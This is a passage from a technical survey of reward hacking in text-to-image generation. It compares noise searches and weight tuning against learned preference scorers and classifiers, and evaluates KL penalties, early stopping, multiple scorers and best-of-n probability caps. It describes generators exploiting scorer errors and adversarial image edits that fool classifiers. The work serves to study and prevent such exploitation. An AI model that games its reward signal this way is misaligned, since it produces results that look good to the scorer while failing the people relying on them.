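The other example uses Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the prompt "black duck" and the average pixel brightness as the score. The duck looked blue after about 20 steps and white after 50. This failure differs from the one on the ring because a white duck is a realistic subject, so the image may be close to the manifold of photographs even though it is far from what the generator normally produces for this prompt. The error was leaving the prompt out of the goal, since brightness is not a learned scorer and is correctly higher for a white duck than for a black one. Tang and colleagues measured the drift with CLIP and another model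 that compares images with text, so their figures for this experiment concern fidelity to the prompt more than realism.

To detect improbable noise, they cut z into m pieces of k entries each, z₁ to z_m, and compute

M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢ‖ and M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖.

M₁ measures how far the average piece is from zero, and M₂ how far the entries are from being uncorrelated with a variance of 1. Both should be small for Gaussian noise. A standard inequality limits the probability of an M₁ at least as large as the one observed to

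p₁ = min(1, 2·exp(−mM₁²/(2k))),

and a similar one gives a limit p₂ for M₂. The default is k = 2, so 16,384 entries make 8,192 pairs. If every entry is 0.05 too high, M₁ is about 0.07 and p₁ is about 1 in 14,000, although the length looks normal. The vector of zeros passes the first test, but its M₂ is 1, which makes p₂ practically zero.

The order of the entries makes no difference to their probability under a Gaussian distribution. Tang and colleagues therefore shuffle the entries many times and maximize

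r(M(z)) + γ · (average over shuffles of log p₁ + log p₂),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the brightness experiments, and in the reverse ones that made white animals darker, the penalty slowed the search slightly. At about the same score, the animals were more likely to keep the colour in the prompt, and some of the brightness or darkness went into the background instead.

However, the penalty averaged over all shuffles is the same for z as for any rearrangement of z. Sorting a typical noise vector from its smallest entry to its largest therefore leaves the penalty unchanged, even though a random draw would almost never be sorted. The test that Pasquini and colleagues applied to GAN codes had the same weakness.

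### Weaker drift with preference scorers

Tang and colleagues also used three scorers that learned from human judgements: an aesthetic predictor, HPS v2 and PickScore. Without a penalty, the noise became improbable much more slowly than in the brightness experiment. They suggest that this is mainly because the aesthetic predictor gives low scores to out-of-distribution images. They therefore reduced γ from 1 to 0.1. When they optimized the aesthetic score without the penalty, the images' HPS v2 and PickScore ratings fell over time. Adding the penalty prevented this decline, and the average aesthetic score still rose from 5.37 to 8.59.

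This is reassuring about drift but is little evidence about the scorer's other errors. A scorer that gives strange images low scores keeps the search among ordinary ones, but it may still rank those wrongly. The noise statistics cannot detect wrong rankings. Comparison with the other two scorers might reveal them, but all three build on CLIP, so they may share some errors.

Another of their experiments compares pixels and noise more directly. An optimizer that can get an image's score but not the scorer's gradient can estimate the gradient by making small random changes and recording how the score changes. Tang and colleagues tried this with changes to the pixels and with changes to z, which gives a slightly different generated image each time. With the aesthetic predictor, the pixel version worked poorly and the noise version was much faster. They conclude that this scorer works only on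 proper images, which excludes pictures with random pixel noise. A second advantage of the noise version is that it changes the image only in ways the generator can easily produce, so the estimate approximates JJᵀ∇r, with the generator's filter already applied, instead of ∇r.

### Searching the noise at every step

Some samplers add fresh noise at each step, and a search can optimize all of it. Over 50 steps, the added noise contributes up to 819,200 variables, on top of the 16,384 in the starting noise. Tang and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of the added noise reproduces any run of the deterministic sampler. The highest score a search can reach by changing all the noise is therefore at least as high as the highest it can reach by changing only the starting noise. In their experiments, the score also rose faster when the search changed all the noise.

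They present this as an advantage, but the inequality applies to false peaks too. The larger search space contains every exploit of the smaller one and perhaps many more. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that a larger space leads to more exploitation. With the number of optimization steps fixed, DNO's average aesthetic score grew steadily with the number of sampling steps, which they interpret as reward hacking. A simple explanation is that each sampling step gives the optimizer another 16,384 numbers to adjust.

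Other methods search over more than the sampler's own noise. *Training Free Guided Flow Matching with Optimal Control* (2024) adds adjustable controls along the path from noise to image, and treats the search by Ben-Hamu and colleagues as the special case with a single control. These controls are not random draws and have no typical set, so a different penalty has to limit them.

### Whether a limit on noise is enough

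Zhai and colleagues argue that limits on noise cannot prevent reward hacking, because two noise vectors can be close together and still produce very different images. They show examples of this and give a proof for a simple process,

x_{t−1} = θx_t + ε_t,

where θ is a fixed number and ε_t is random noise with variance σ². If the process starts from z in one case and from z′ in the other, the KL divergence between the two distributions of final outputs is, after many steps, about

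(θ² − 1)/(2σ²) · (z − z′)²,

provided that θ is greater than 1. With σ = 1, the factor in front is 1.5 for θ = 2 and 49.5 for θ = 10, and it can be as large as one likes.

For any particular θ, however, the divergence shrinks to zero as z′ approaches z. The proof shows that no single conversion from distance in noise to distance in images holds for every model. Closeness in noise may still be useful for a given model, depending on how sharply that model's images change as the noise changes.

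The argument also concerns a limit on distance from the starting noise, but DNO penalizes atypical noise, not distance. A search can move far without its noise becoming atypical. For example, two independent draws of 16,384 numbers are about 181 apart (128 × √2), yet both are typical, and they usually give different pictures that both suit the prompt.

A better argument for the same conclusion starts from the toy case, where the scorer has a false peak at t = 4, a rare value for a single random number. Among 16,384 random numbers, about one is usually beyond 4 or −4, so a search could set one chosen entry to 4 and the vector would still look ordinary. The earlier calculation from Fawzi and colleagues' inequality gives a more general result. If one noise vector in a million leads to an exploit, at least half of all vectors are within 4.75 of one that does. A move of that size at right angles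 to z changes its length only from 128 to 128.09, so a test would have to check that particular direction to detect it. Keeping the noise typical, or close to the starting point, therefore cannot guarantee a correctly scored image.

### MIRA's penalty and its results

MIRA compares images instead of noise. From a starting noise z₀, it aims to maximize

r(x) − β · KL(p(x | z) ‖ p(x | z₀)),

where p(x | z) is the distribution of images that the sampler produces from z, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

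This makes sense if z is only the starting noise and the sampler adds more at random. With a deterministic sampler, each z produces one image, so p(x | z) has no spread. The KL divergence is then zero if the two images are identical and infinite otherwise. The same problem arises if the search controls the noise at every step, as Zhai and colleagues do in their experiments.

In practice they replace the divergence with S(z₀) − S(z), where

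S(z) = Σ σ_t²‖s_t‖².

Here σ_t² is the variance of the noise at step t, and s_t is the gradient of the log-density of the partly denoised image. A KL divergence cannot be negative, but this difference is negative whenever S(z) is larger than S(z₀). Increasing S(z) further then improves the search objective. Zhai and colleagues saw small negative values, which they attribute to sampling variation. Under the Gaussian formula in their derivation, σ_t²‖s_t‖² is the squared length of the standardized noise added at step t, so the penalty would limit the noise after all. Their experiments are therefore evidence about this formula, but only weak evidence for the theory that led to it.

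The main experiments targeted the aesthetic predictor, using Stable Diffusion v1.5 and prompts naming 45 animals. DNO ran with its own noise penalty. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, compared each method's images with those of the unmodified generator. CMMD, a distance between two sets of images based on their CLIP embeddings, measured drift from 900 images from the unmodified generator.

| Method | Average aesthetic score | Preferred by GPT-4o to the unmodified generator | Drift (CMMD) |
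|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 5.37 | – | – |
| Best of 50 random images | 6.11 | 55.6% | – |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 60.0% | 0.063 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 42.2% | 0.281 |

In a separate study with 100 volunteers, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3 per cent of comparisons.

DNO's row shows clear reward over-optimization. The score rose by 3.7 points, but GPT-4o judged the results worse than unoptimized images, even though a penalty kept the noise typical. One image with a high aesthetic score did not show the fly it was supposed to show. The GPT-4o figures need some caution because GPT-4o, unlike the volunteers, was told to favour soft lighting and be wary of vivid colours, which counts against the usual look of over-optimized images.

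The case for MIRA is weaker. It raised the aesthetic score by only 0.28, about a thirteenth of DNO's gain and less than half of what choosing the best of 50 random images achieved. A search that hardly moves will naturally stay close to the original generator. Comparing the two methods at equal scores would be more informative. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, DNO averaged 5.75 after one minute, and its images at that point might have been no worse than MIRA's.

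MIRA's advantage over DNO was also much smaller on SDXL, a larger generator, with HPS v2 as the target. People preferred MIRA's images in 55.75 per cent of comparisons. Both the generator and the scorer had changed, so it is unclear which change reduced the advantage.

### Stopping early and combining scorers

Eyring and colleagues almost state the harmlessness claim outright when they write that a well-calibrated one-step generator with fixed weights should not show reward hacking if the noise stays near its original distribution. But they also say that finding the noise with the highest score is undesirable, because it could produce adversarial images that exploit the scorers. If the search has to stop short of the maximum, the harmlessness claim needs qualification.

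Their method, ReNO, has several safeguards. It adds the length term K(z), limits the size of each gradient and stops after 50 steps. It also maximizes a weighted sum of four scorers (ImageReward, HPS v2, PickScore and CLIP's caption score), so an error in one counts for less if the others do not share it. The limit on gradients is fairly loose. With ReNO's momentum, 50 gradients in the same direction could move the noise by about 205, more than the typical distance between two random draws. In practice, though, the final images keep many details of the initial ones.

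Using several scorers helped. With the one-step generator SD-Turbo, maximizing CLIP's caption score alone lowered the average aesthetic rating from 5.65 to 5.48, while maximizing all four scores together raised it to 5.70. Maximizing all four also made the colours, shapes and textures of objects more accurate, as measured by a separate model that answers questions about images.

Eyring and colleagues then left each scorer out of the search in turn and checked whether its rating still improved. With SD-Turbo, it improved for 80 to 95 per cent of the images. HPS v2, PickScore and the CLIP scorer share an architecture, so agreement among them is weak evidence of real improvement. ImageReward is built on a different model, and its rating improved for 90 per cent of images when it was left out. People also preferred the ReNO images to SD-Turbo's ordinary ones 77 per cent of the time. A short search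 against several scorers therefore brought real improvements, but the experiments do not separate the effect of keeping the noise typical from the effect of stopping early.

The aesthetic predictor was less reliable as a target. Eyring and colleagues tried it briefly and found that its score rose but the images did not consistently improve. They suspect that the predictor is easier to exploit because its score does not depend on the prompt.

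### Ordinary noise that still overfits the scorer

All these searches alter the noise, so any exploitation of the scorer could still come from a subtle departure from typical noise that the tests missed. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) largely removes this doubt. Its simplest method draws many noise vectors at random from a Gaussian distribution, generates an image from each and keeps the image with the highest score, so the chosen noise is never altered.

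The experiments used FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with 200 varied prompts and a limit of 96 candidates per prompt. The "combined ranking" averages an image's ranks under the aesthetic predictor, CLIP and ImageReward. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal language model, graded the results out of 100.

| Target of the search | Aesthetic score | CLIP caption score | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
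| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.04 |
| CLIP caption score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.15 |
| Combined ranking | 6.06 | 0.77 | 88.18 |

Searching for a high aesthetic score slightly lowered the caption score, and searching for a high caption score lowered the aesthetic score. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, using "verifier" to mean a scorer. They stress that the images remain within the distribution the generator learned and that quality did not collapse. Gemini's average grade improved with every search, which supports their view.

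The harm is clearer on prompts that test whether objects have the right properties. Choosing images by their aesthetic score reduced accuracy on textures from 0.63 to 0.58, while choosing them by ImageReward raised it to 0.74. Neither the noise nor the generator had drifted. The aesthetic predictor gave higher scores to images that followed the prompt less closely, so the search did harm even though it stayed within the generator's ordinary output.

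In another experiment, Ma and colleagues generated images for ImageNet categories and selected those a classifier recognized most confidently. As the number of candidates grew, the Inception Score kept improving, but FID eventually worsened. A larger share of the generated images resembled real ones, but together they covered less of the real images' variety. The collection could therefore be too uniform even if each image was realistic, and checking images one at a time would not reveal this.

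Ma and colleagues hoped that more local searches would overfit less. One such search tries a few noise vectors at a fixed small distance from the current one and moves to the best. Another adds some noise back to a partly denoised image, denoises it again in several ways and keeps the best results. On ImageNet, both preserved more variety than choosing among independent draws. On the text prompts, both got slightly lower target scores with the same budget, and slightly lower grades from Gemini. When they made the local steps larger on ImageNet, FID again began to worsen. Much of the protection against overfitting therefore seems to come from searching less widely.

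Researchers continue to apply noise search to new tasks. To save computation, *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) proposes a scorer that rates unfinished images after a few steps, before the decoder turns them into pixels. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that the images such searches find could serve as adversarial examples against scorers, but adds that they could also help train more robust scorers, as happened with Zhou and colleagues' detectors.

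## Changing the generator's weights

Weight tuning retrains the generator until ordinary random noise produces high-scoring images, rather than searching for favourable noise for each image. The training takes a lot of compute, but generating an image afterwards takes no longer than before. However, any scorer error the training exploits can also affect images for prompts not used in training.

### How one image's score changes the others

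Weight tuning maximizes the average score

F(w) = E_z[r(G_w(z))],

where E_z is the average over random noise z. Text-to-image models average over prompts as well. Since the distribution of z does not depend on the weights w, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

∇F = E_z[K(z)ᵀ∇ₓr(G_w(z))].

As before, each column of K(z) records how the image from z responds to one weight. After a step η∇F, the image from any noise vector z′ moves, to first order, by

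Δx(z′) = η · E_z[K(z′)K(z)ᵀ∇ₓr(G_w(z))].

When the generator's weights change, each image moves in response to the gradients of all images, not only its own as in a pixel or latent search. The term K(z′)K(z)ᵀ determines how strongly a change made for one image carries over to another.

Nothing in this formula keeps the images within the generator's original range. In the toy case, raising the weight b moved the whole line of outputs off the manifold. Every z was still an ordinary random draw, so tests for atypical noise cannot detect this kind of drift.

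### Two routes to the gradient

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways of training a flow model to raise a score. One differentiates through the whole generation process, and the other approximates a policy gradient.

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) present DRaFT, which generates an image and backpropagates its score through the scorer, the decoder and the sampling steps to the generator's weights. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) present a very similar method, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. They estimate that a plain implementation would need about a terabyte of memory. Training only a small set of added weights halves this, and recomputing intermediate results, as noise searches do, reduces it to 15 gigabytes.

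Both groups had trouble backpropagating through many sampling steps. When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through every step, the generator produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs, so they instead backpropagate through a random number of steps between 0 and 50. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients explode. Backpropagating through all 50 steps raised the average HPS v2 score from 0.270 to 0.303, but backpropagating through only the last step raised it to 0.347. Training on the last step still changes the other steps, because every step uses the same weights.

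Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, take the other route with a method called DDPO. They use a sampler that adds noise at every step, so that each partly denoised image x_{t−1} is a random draw from a Gaussian whose mean μ depends on the weights. Because the derivative of a probability p equals p times the derivative of log p, the gradient of the average score is

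∇F = E[r(x₀) · Σ ∇_w log p_w(x_{t−1} | x_t)],

where x₀ is the finished image and the sum runs over the steps. For a Gaussian with variance σ², each term is (∂μ/∂w)ᵀ(x_{t−1} − μ)/σ². The update moves the means towards the random deviations that happened to precede high scores. It needs only the score itself, so the target can even be something without a gradient, such as the size of a compressed file.

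An ordinary flow model adds no noise along the way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore add noise at each step and correct for it, so that the images at every stage have the same distribution as before. For each prompt they generate a group of images and replace each score by an advantage,

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Scores of 5, 6 and 7 give advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 5.99, 6 and 6.01. Once the images in a group are nearly equal in quality, tiny errors in the scorer can therefore have as much influence as real differences had earlier.

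Flow-GRPO restrains changes to the generator by limiting how much one update can benefit from changing the probability of a step, and by penalizing the KL divergence from the original generator. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that the limit has no effect if every update uses fresh samples from the current generator. In that case, only the KL penalty restrains the changes.

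The direct route is much faster. With the aesthetic predictor as the target, DRaFT learned more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained generators on the names of common animals and then tested them on other animals:

| Generator | Aesthetic score, training animals | Aesthetic score, new animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 5.73 | 5.64 |
| DDPO | 7.18 | 6.82 |
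| AlignProp | 8.94 | 8.71 |

In principle, the direct route should also be more prone to adversarial patterns than a policy gradient. It follows the scorer's pixel gradient, which in ordinary networks points mostly away from the image manifold. A policy gradient uses only images that the generator already produces by chance. These experiments don't test this prediction, because they compare the two methods at equal compute rather than at equal scores.

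### Whether sharing removes the noise

An exploit that works for only a few images adds little to the average score. In the toy case, the false peak at t = 4 is 12 points high, but with a = 1 it raises the average by only about 0.01 because so few outputs land on it. Averaging should also suppress the noise patterns that a pixel search finds, if they differ from image to image.

Suppose the generator's only trainable weights are a single pattern that it adds to every image. K is then the identity matrix, and each update adds η times the average pixel gradient to the pattern. Suppose also that each image's gradient has length 1, with a component of length 0.1 that is the same for all images and a remainder that points in a random direction. The shared component is only 1 per cent of the squared length. DRaFT's smaller runs took 2,000 steps with four images each. If the gradients stayed like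 this throughout, the shared components would add up to a length of 200η and the random ones to only about 22η, so the shared component would account for nearly 99 per cent of the final pattern's squared length.

The averaging removes patterns that differ between images, whether or not they are meaningless. It leaves intact any meaningless pattern that raises the score of every image. Melamed and colleagues proved that such patterns exist for two-layer networks, and the toy scorer has one because its slope in the u direction is constant.

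Real generators can also change images in far more ways than adding a single shared pattern. They receive the noise and the prompt as inputs, so with enough training they could learn a different adversarial pattern for each image. Training therefore tends to find shared patterns but isn't strictly limited to them.

Tuning a generator's weights can make it produce noise when noise raises the score. Black and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, and the generator learned to add high-frequency noise and sharp edges. With the same kind of goal, DRaFT eventually produced strong textures that obscured the subject, and an octopus with more than eight arms. Neither result is an exploit, because file size is not a learned scorer and noisy images really are hard to compress.

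A better test is whether tuning against a classifier produces invisible noise or visible changes. Clark and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for images of bears, dogs and mice, and tuned it until ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the images as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures. The researchers conclude that the classifier relies heavily on texture.

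This exploit is visible and can apply to many images, as one would expect if sharing weights across images favours general cues over image-specific noise. But the evidence is only example images, and sharing may not be the reason. Training did not change the decoder that turns latent codes into pixels, and this fixed decoder may have made fine pixel patterns harder to produce.

### Shared styles

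Preference scorers tend to push the whole output towards one style. When DDPO optimised for the aesthetic predictor's score, a generator of naturalistic animals began making artistic drawings. This reflected the predictor's training data, in which the highest-rated images were mostly artworks. HPS v2 generally made DRaFT's images more colourful and less like photographs. DRaFT also overdid the detail, producing elaborate images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

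A generator can acquire a style that the scorer doesn't directly reward. Black and colleagues also scored images by how closely a description from LLaVA, a vision-language model, matched the prompt. After training, images for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" matched the prompts much better, but nearly all became more like cartoons. They suggest that the original training data may show such scenes mostly as cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognize simple drawings more easily. Only the second explanation would be a bias in the scorer.

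In Clark and colleagues' experiments, training on HPS v2's own prompt collection raised the average test score from 0.270 to 0.347. Training on a different prompt collection produced 83 per cent of this gain. Training on PickScore instead of HPS v2 produced only 23 per cent, although both scorers are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model. The gain therefore carried over well to new prompts but poorly to a new scorer. Some of the difference between scorers may reflect real disagreement between the two groups of raters rather than exploitation.

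### Why the images become alike

When DRaFT trained a generator on 45 animal names to raise its aesthetic predictor score, the images improved at first. Later, the generator collapsed to producing very similar high-scoring images. Clark and colleagues call this reward hacking and see it as a sign of deficiencies in the scorer.

However, a perfect scorer could cause the same collapse. Give the toy generator a third weight c, so that

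G_w(z) = (cz + a, b).

Without the spike, the average score is −(a − 1)² − c² + 5b. Each gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies c by 0.8, so c falls from 1 to about 0.012 after 20 steps, and all noise vectors then give almost the same image. The average true quality also contains −c², so optimizing it directly would remove the variety too. If one image scores higher than all others, the average of single-image scores is highest when the generator produces only that image.

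The aesthetic predictor makes this worse because it ignores the prompt, so the same image can score well whether the prompt asks for a cat or a horse. Clark and colleagues tried randomly switching off parts of the predictor during training, but the images collapsed even when they switched off 95 per cent. They also rewarded differences between images generated together. A large enough reward increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score, and the images could become overly stylized.

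### Tuning the weights for one image

An exploit has to work across many images only if the weights are tuned on many images. Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, tune a generator's weights separately for each photograph. They first find the code that makes StyleGAN-XL, a GAN trained on ImageNet, produce the closest match to the photograph. Then they fix the code and change the weights so that a classifier chooses a randomly selected wrong label. Other terms in the objective keep the image close to the original and push StyleGAN-XL's discriminator, the network trained to tell generated images from real ones, to classify it as real. The tuning stops when the image has changed by more than a set amount.

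In one image the search removed a mantis's eye, and in others it changed the type of a racing car or removed the writing on an airship. These changes look quite different from pixel noise.

| Images | Accuracy of PRIME-ResNet50 | Accuracy of FAN-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| After tuning the generator's weights | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| After a standard pixel search | 2.4% | – |

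Both classifiers had been designed or trained to be robust. In a study with 40 images, 25 participants labelled 90 per cent of the tuned images correctly, compared with 95 per cent of the real photographs. They rated the tuned images' realism at 3.55 out of 5 on average. Most of the classifier's new mistakes were therefore probably real errors, although imperfect copies of the photographs may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

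These are close to on-manifold exploits, even though a search over the generator's weights can easily leave the manifold. Their realism came from the discriminator, the penalty on changes and the early stop, which are probably also why this search fooled the classifier less often than the pixel search.

### Keeping the weights close

Luo and colleagues train fast generators almost entirely by maximizing scores. Their method, called R0 or Reward-Instruct, starts from a pretrained diffusion model and uses no further image data. They warn that the outputs can "resemble adversarial attacks" on the scorers unless something restrains the training.

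Luo and colleagues also found that the usual way of restraining the generator can fail. Two earlier methods add a term meant to keep a fast generator close to the diffusion model it came from. In one of them, the scorer's gradient overwhelmed this term. Both methods worked with other scorers but collapsed when the team used HPS v2.1.

Luo and colleagues instead penalize the squared distance between the new and the pretrained weights, because they believe the pretrained weights capture the image manifold. They also randomly vary how much fresh noise each sampling step adds. With these measures, training on HPS v2.1 gave reasonable images, though using a single scorer still made the colours too saturated.

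Distance between weights is only a rough guide to distance between images. In the toy case, subtracting λ(a² + b²)/2 from the average score makes training stop at a = 2/(2 + λ) and b = 5/λ. The original generator has an average quality of −2, and shifting its outputs can raise this to −1 at best. With the best λ, about 18, training with the penalty reaches only −1.89, because the penalty applies equally to the useful change in a and the harmful change in b.

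A KL penalty distinguishes between them. Let the images vary in u with a standard deviation of 0.01, as in the earlier flow example. The KL divergence from the original generator is then a²/2 + 5,000b², so a shift along u, where images hardly vary, adds 10,000 times as much to it as an equal shift in the other direction. If we subtract 0.1 times this divergence from the score, training stops at a ≈ 0.95 and b = 0.005, with an average quality of about −1.002. This example favours KL because the scorer's only serious error lies off the manifold.

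Low-rank updates, known as LoRA, are another way to limit how the weights can change. LoRA leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and adds BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank of 8 reduces the trainable values from a million to 16,000. With LoRA, AlignProp trains about 800,000 values instead of 800 million.

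LoRA saves memory but does little to prevent exploitation. Even a rank-1 update can add a fixed pattern to a layer's output, with a strength that depends on the input, and this is well suited to an exploit that works across many inputs. DRaFT collapsed with rank-8 updates. In AlignProp, LoRA reached a higher HPS v2 score than tuning all the weights (3.30 against 3.09, on a scale ten times as large as Clark and colleagues'), so it did not limit the optimization.

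Clark and colleagues found that scaling down the weight update after training worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. They multiplied the update by a number below 1, which gives images between those of the original and fully tuned models. They trained on HPS v2 and used PickScore to check for overfitting. Their KL penalty covered only the last sampling step, however, so the comparison may understate what a penalty on every step can do.

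### What a KL penalty changes

Flow-GRPO computes the penalty at every step. Each step is a Gaussian draw with the same variance in both generators, so its KL divergence is the squared distance between the two means divided by twice the variance. The sum over all steps is at least as large as the divergence between the two generators' distributions of finished images, so it is a conservative substitute for that divergence, which cannot be computed directly.

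Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three targets, with and without the penalty. The first, GenEval, checks whether an image has the right objects, colours and positions. The second checks the spelling of words in the image, and the third is PickScore. A separate model, DeQA, rated the quality of images for other prompts. The original generator's images scored 4.07.

| Target | Target score without KL | Target score with KL | DeQA without KL | DeQA with KL |
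|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Text accuracy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

For GenEval and text, the KL penalty preserved quality and left the target score almost unchanged, though training took longer. With PickScore, quality did not fall even without the penalty, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overlap between PickScore and the measures they used to check quality. However, variety did fall without the penalty, and different noise vectors gave nearly identical images. Adding the penalty prevented this. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, but they still saw occasional reward hacking for some prompts.

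Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that a KL penalty slows the growth of the score, but that images from runs with and without the penalty show similar hacking at similar scores. Their results suggest that the penalty mainly delays hacking.

Liu and colleagues' GenEval result seems to contradict this as a general rule, because the two generators had the same score but very different quality. But GenEval scores cannot exceed 1, so a generator trained without a penalty could keep losing quality after its score had almost stopped rising. The strength of the penalty probably matters too. Liu and colleagues tuned theirs to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, whereas a weaker penalty might only delay the drift. Liang and colleagues' comparison is qualitative, so the measured evidence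 favours a real benefit from the KL penalty, at least for narrow targets such as counting objects.

### Penalizing only suspicious images

A KL penalty restrains good changes along with bad ones. *GARDO* observes that the penalty can dominate training as the generator improves, and that it discourages useful images that the original generator rarely produced. The paper therefore applies the penalty only to images whose scores look untrustworthy.

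GARDO chooses which images to penalize by comparing the target scorer with two others, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each scorer, it calculates the share of the other images in the batch that score lower than a given image. The image's uncertainty is its share under the target scorer minus its average share under the other two. An image that outscores 95 per cent of the batch on the target, but only 30 and 40 per cent on the others, has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. In the paper's experiments, penalizing roughly the 10 per cent of images with the highest uncertainty was enough to prevent reward hacking.

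This selection depends on disagreement between scorers, not on distance from the original generator as an ordinary KL penalty does. It can therefore catch a realistic image that the target scorer overrates, provided the other two scorers do not share the error. GARDO also periodically replaces the reference generator with a recent version of the one in training. This allows continued improvement, but the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original, so errors that all three scorers share could accumulate.

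### Stopping early and using several scorers

Early stopping limits the amount of optimization, whatever form the exploit would take, but it works only if some other measure shows when to stop. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP's score alone and tracked three other scorers. ICT mainly measures how well an image matches its text, while HPS and HP measure human preference.

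| Training steps | CLIP (target) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Stopping after 200 steps would have achieved nearly half of the final CLIP gain with almost no loss in the preference scores. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP rose by less than one percentage point while HP fell by more than three. Someone who checked only ICT would have seen no reason to stop, because ICT did not measure the aspect of quality that was getting worse. Yet ICT predicts human choices about as accurately as HP does (88 per cent for both, against 73 for HPS and 60 for CLIP).

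Using several scorers as targets, as in ReNO's noise search, brings such checks into training, but it cannot correct errors that the scorers share. One scorer can also dominate a simple weighted sum, so Luo and colleagues rescale each scorer's gradient to the same length before combining the gradients.

Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone often produced the right objects with little or no background. Adding HPS restored richer scenes. With CLIP, HPS v2.1 and GenEval as joint targets, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.92 on GenEval and 0.31 on HPS v2.1, compared with 0.98 and 0.36 when each was the only target. All runs lasted 300 iterations, so the lower scores may partly reflect slower progress on each target. Liang and colleagues say that the additional scorers delayed reward hacking but did not eliminate it, and they still recommend stopping training early.

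One can also use the score to train only some of the sampling steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the early steps mostly determine the content of an image and the late ones its fine details. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that optimizing the late steps merely exaggerates details to suit the scorer, so they apply the preference score only to the middle steps. They report better fidelity, variety and richness than other methods at the same aesthetic score.

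Ba and colleagues object that summing scores ignores how much the highest achievable score varies between prompts. Pushing every image towards the same high target can make the generator exploit the scorer on prompts where no legitimate image could score so well. Their method instead generates many candidates for each prompt and uses as targets those that no other candidate beats on every scorer. It also drops weak scorers when a vision-language model detects early signs of collapse. People preferred its images in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons, but only 17 per cent of the images beat the baseline on all four scorers.

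## What a constraint must limit to prevent exploitation

Low-rank updates, KL penalties and early stopping all restrict an optimizer, but they limit different things. A constraint can require a search to stay within a generator's range, to stay close to its starting point, or to avoid making any outcome much more probable than the generator does. Staying within the range excludes only images that the generator cannot produce, and an invertible flow model can produce every image. Staying close to the starting point does not prevent exploitation when exploits are nearby. Fawzi and colleagues' inequality implies that a search that can move the noise by a distance of 4.75 could raise the probability of an exploit from one in a million to at least one in two.

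A limit on probability works better for rare errors, and it needs no knowledge of where those errors are.

### A cap on probability

Let p be the distribution of the generator's ordinary images and p′ the distribution after optimization. Suppose that for every set A of images

p′(A) ≤ k · p(A),

so nothing becomes more than k times as likely as before. Let E be the set of images that the scorer badly overrates, with base probability e = p(E). Putting A = E gives p′(E) ≤ ke, which is the whole proof. It holds for any scorer and any number of dimensions, and for errors on or off the manifold.

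The cap also limits how much the scorer overrates images on average. Let c(x) be the amount by which the scorer overrates image x, or zero if it doesn't. No image has more than k times its original weight in the new average, so the average of c is at most k times what it was.

Drawing n random images and keeping the highest-scoring one satisfies the cap with k = n. Each draw has probability e of landing in E, so the chance that any of the n draws does, including the one kept, is at most ne. In the toy case, about 2 draws in 100,000 land on the false peak, so with n = 50 the risk is at most 0.1 per cent.

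Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution for a generator with finitely many outputs, all with different scores. Let F be the probability that a random output scores no higher than y, and F₋ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns y with probability

Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ = (F − F₋)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²F₋ + … + F₋ⁿ⁻¹).

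The first factor is y's original probability. The second is a sum of n terms, each at most 1, so it again multiplies that probability by at most n.

The cap helps little against common errors. If the scorer overrates one image in twenty, the bound reaches 100 per cent at k = 20. Ma and colleagues chose among at most 96 random candidates, but selecting by the aesthetic predictor still made textures less accurate. This error was common because the predictor scores every image without using the prompt.

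### Quantilizers

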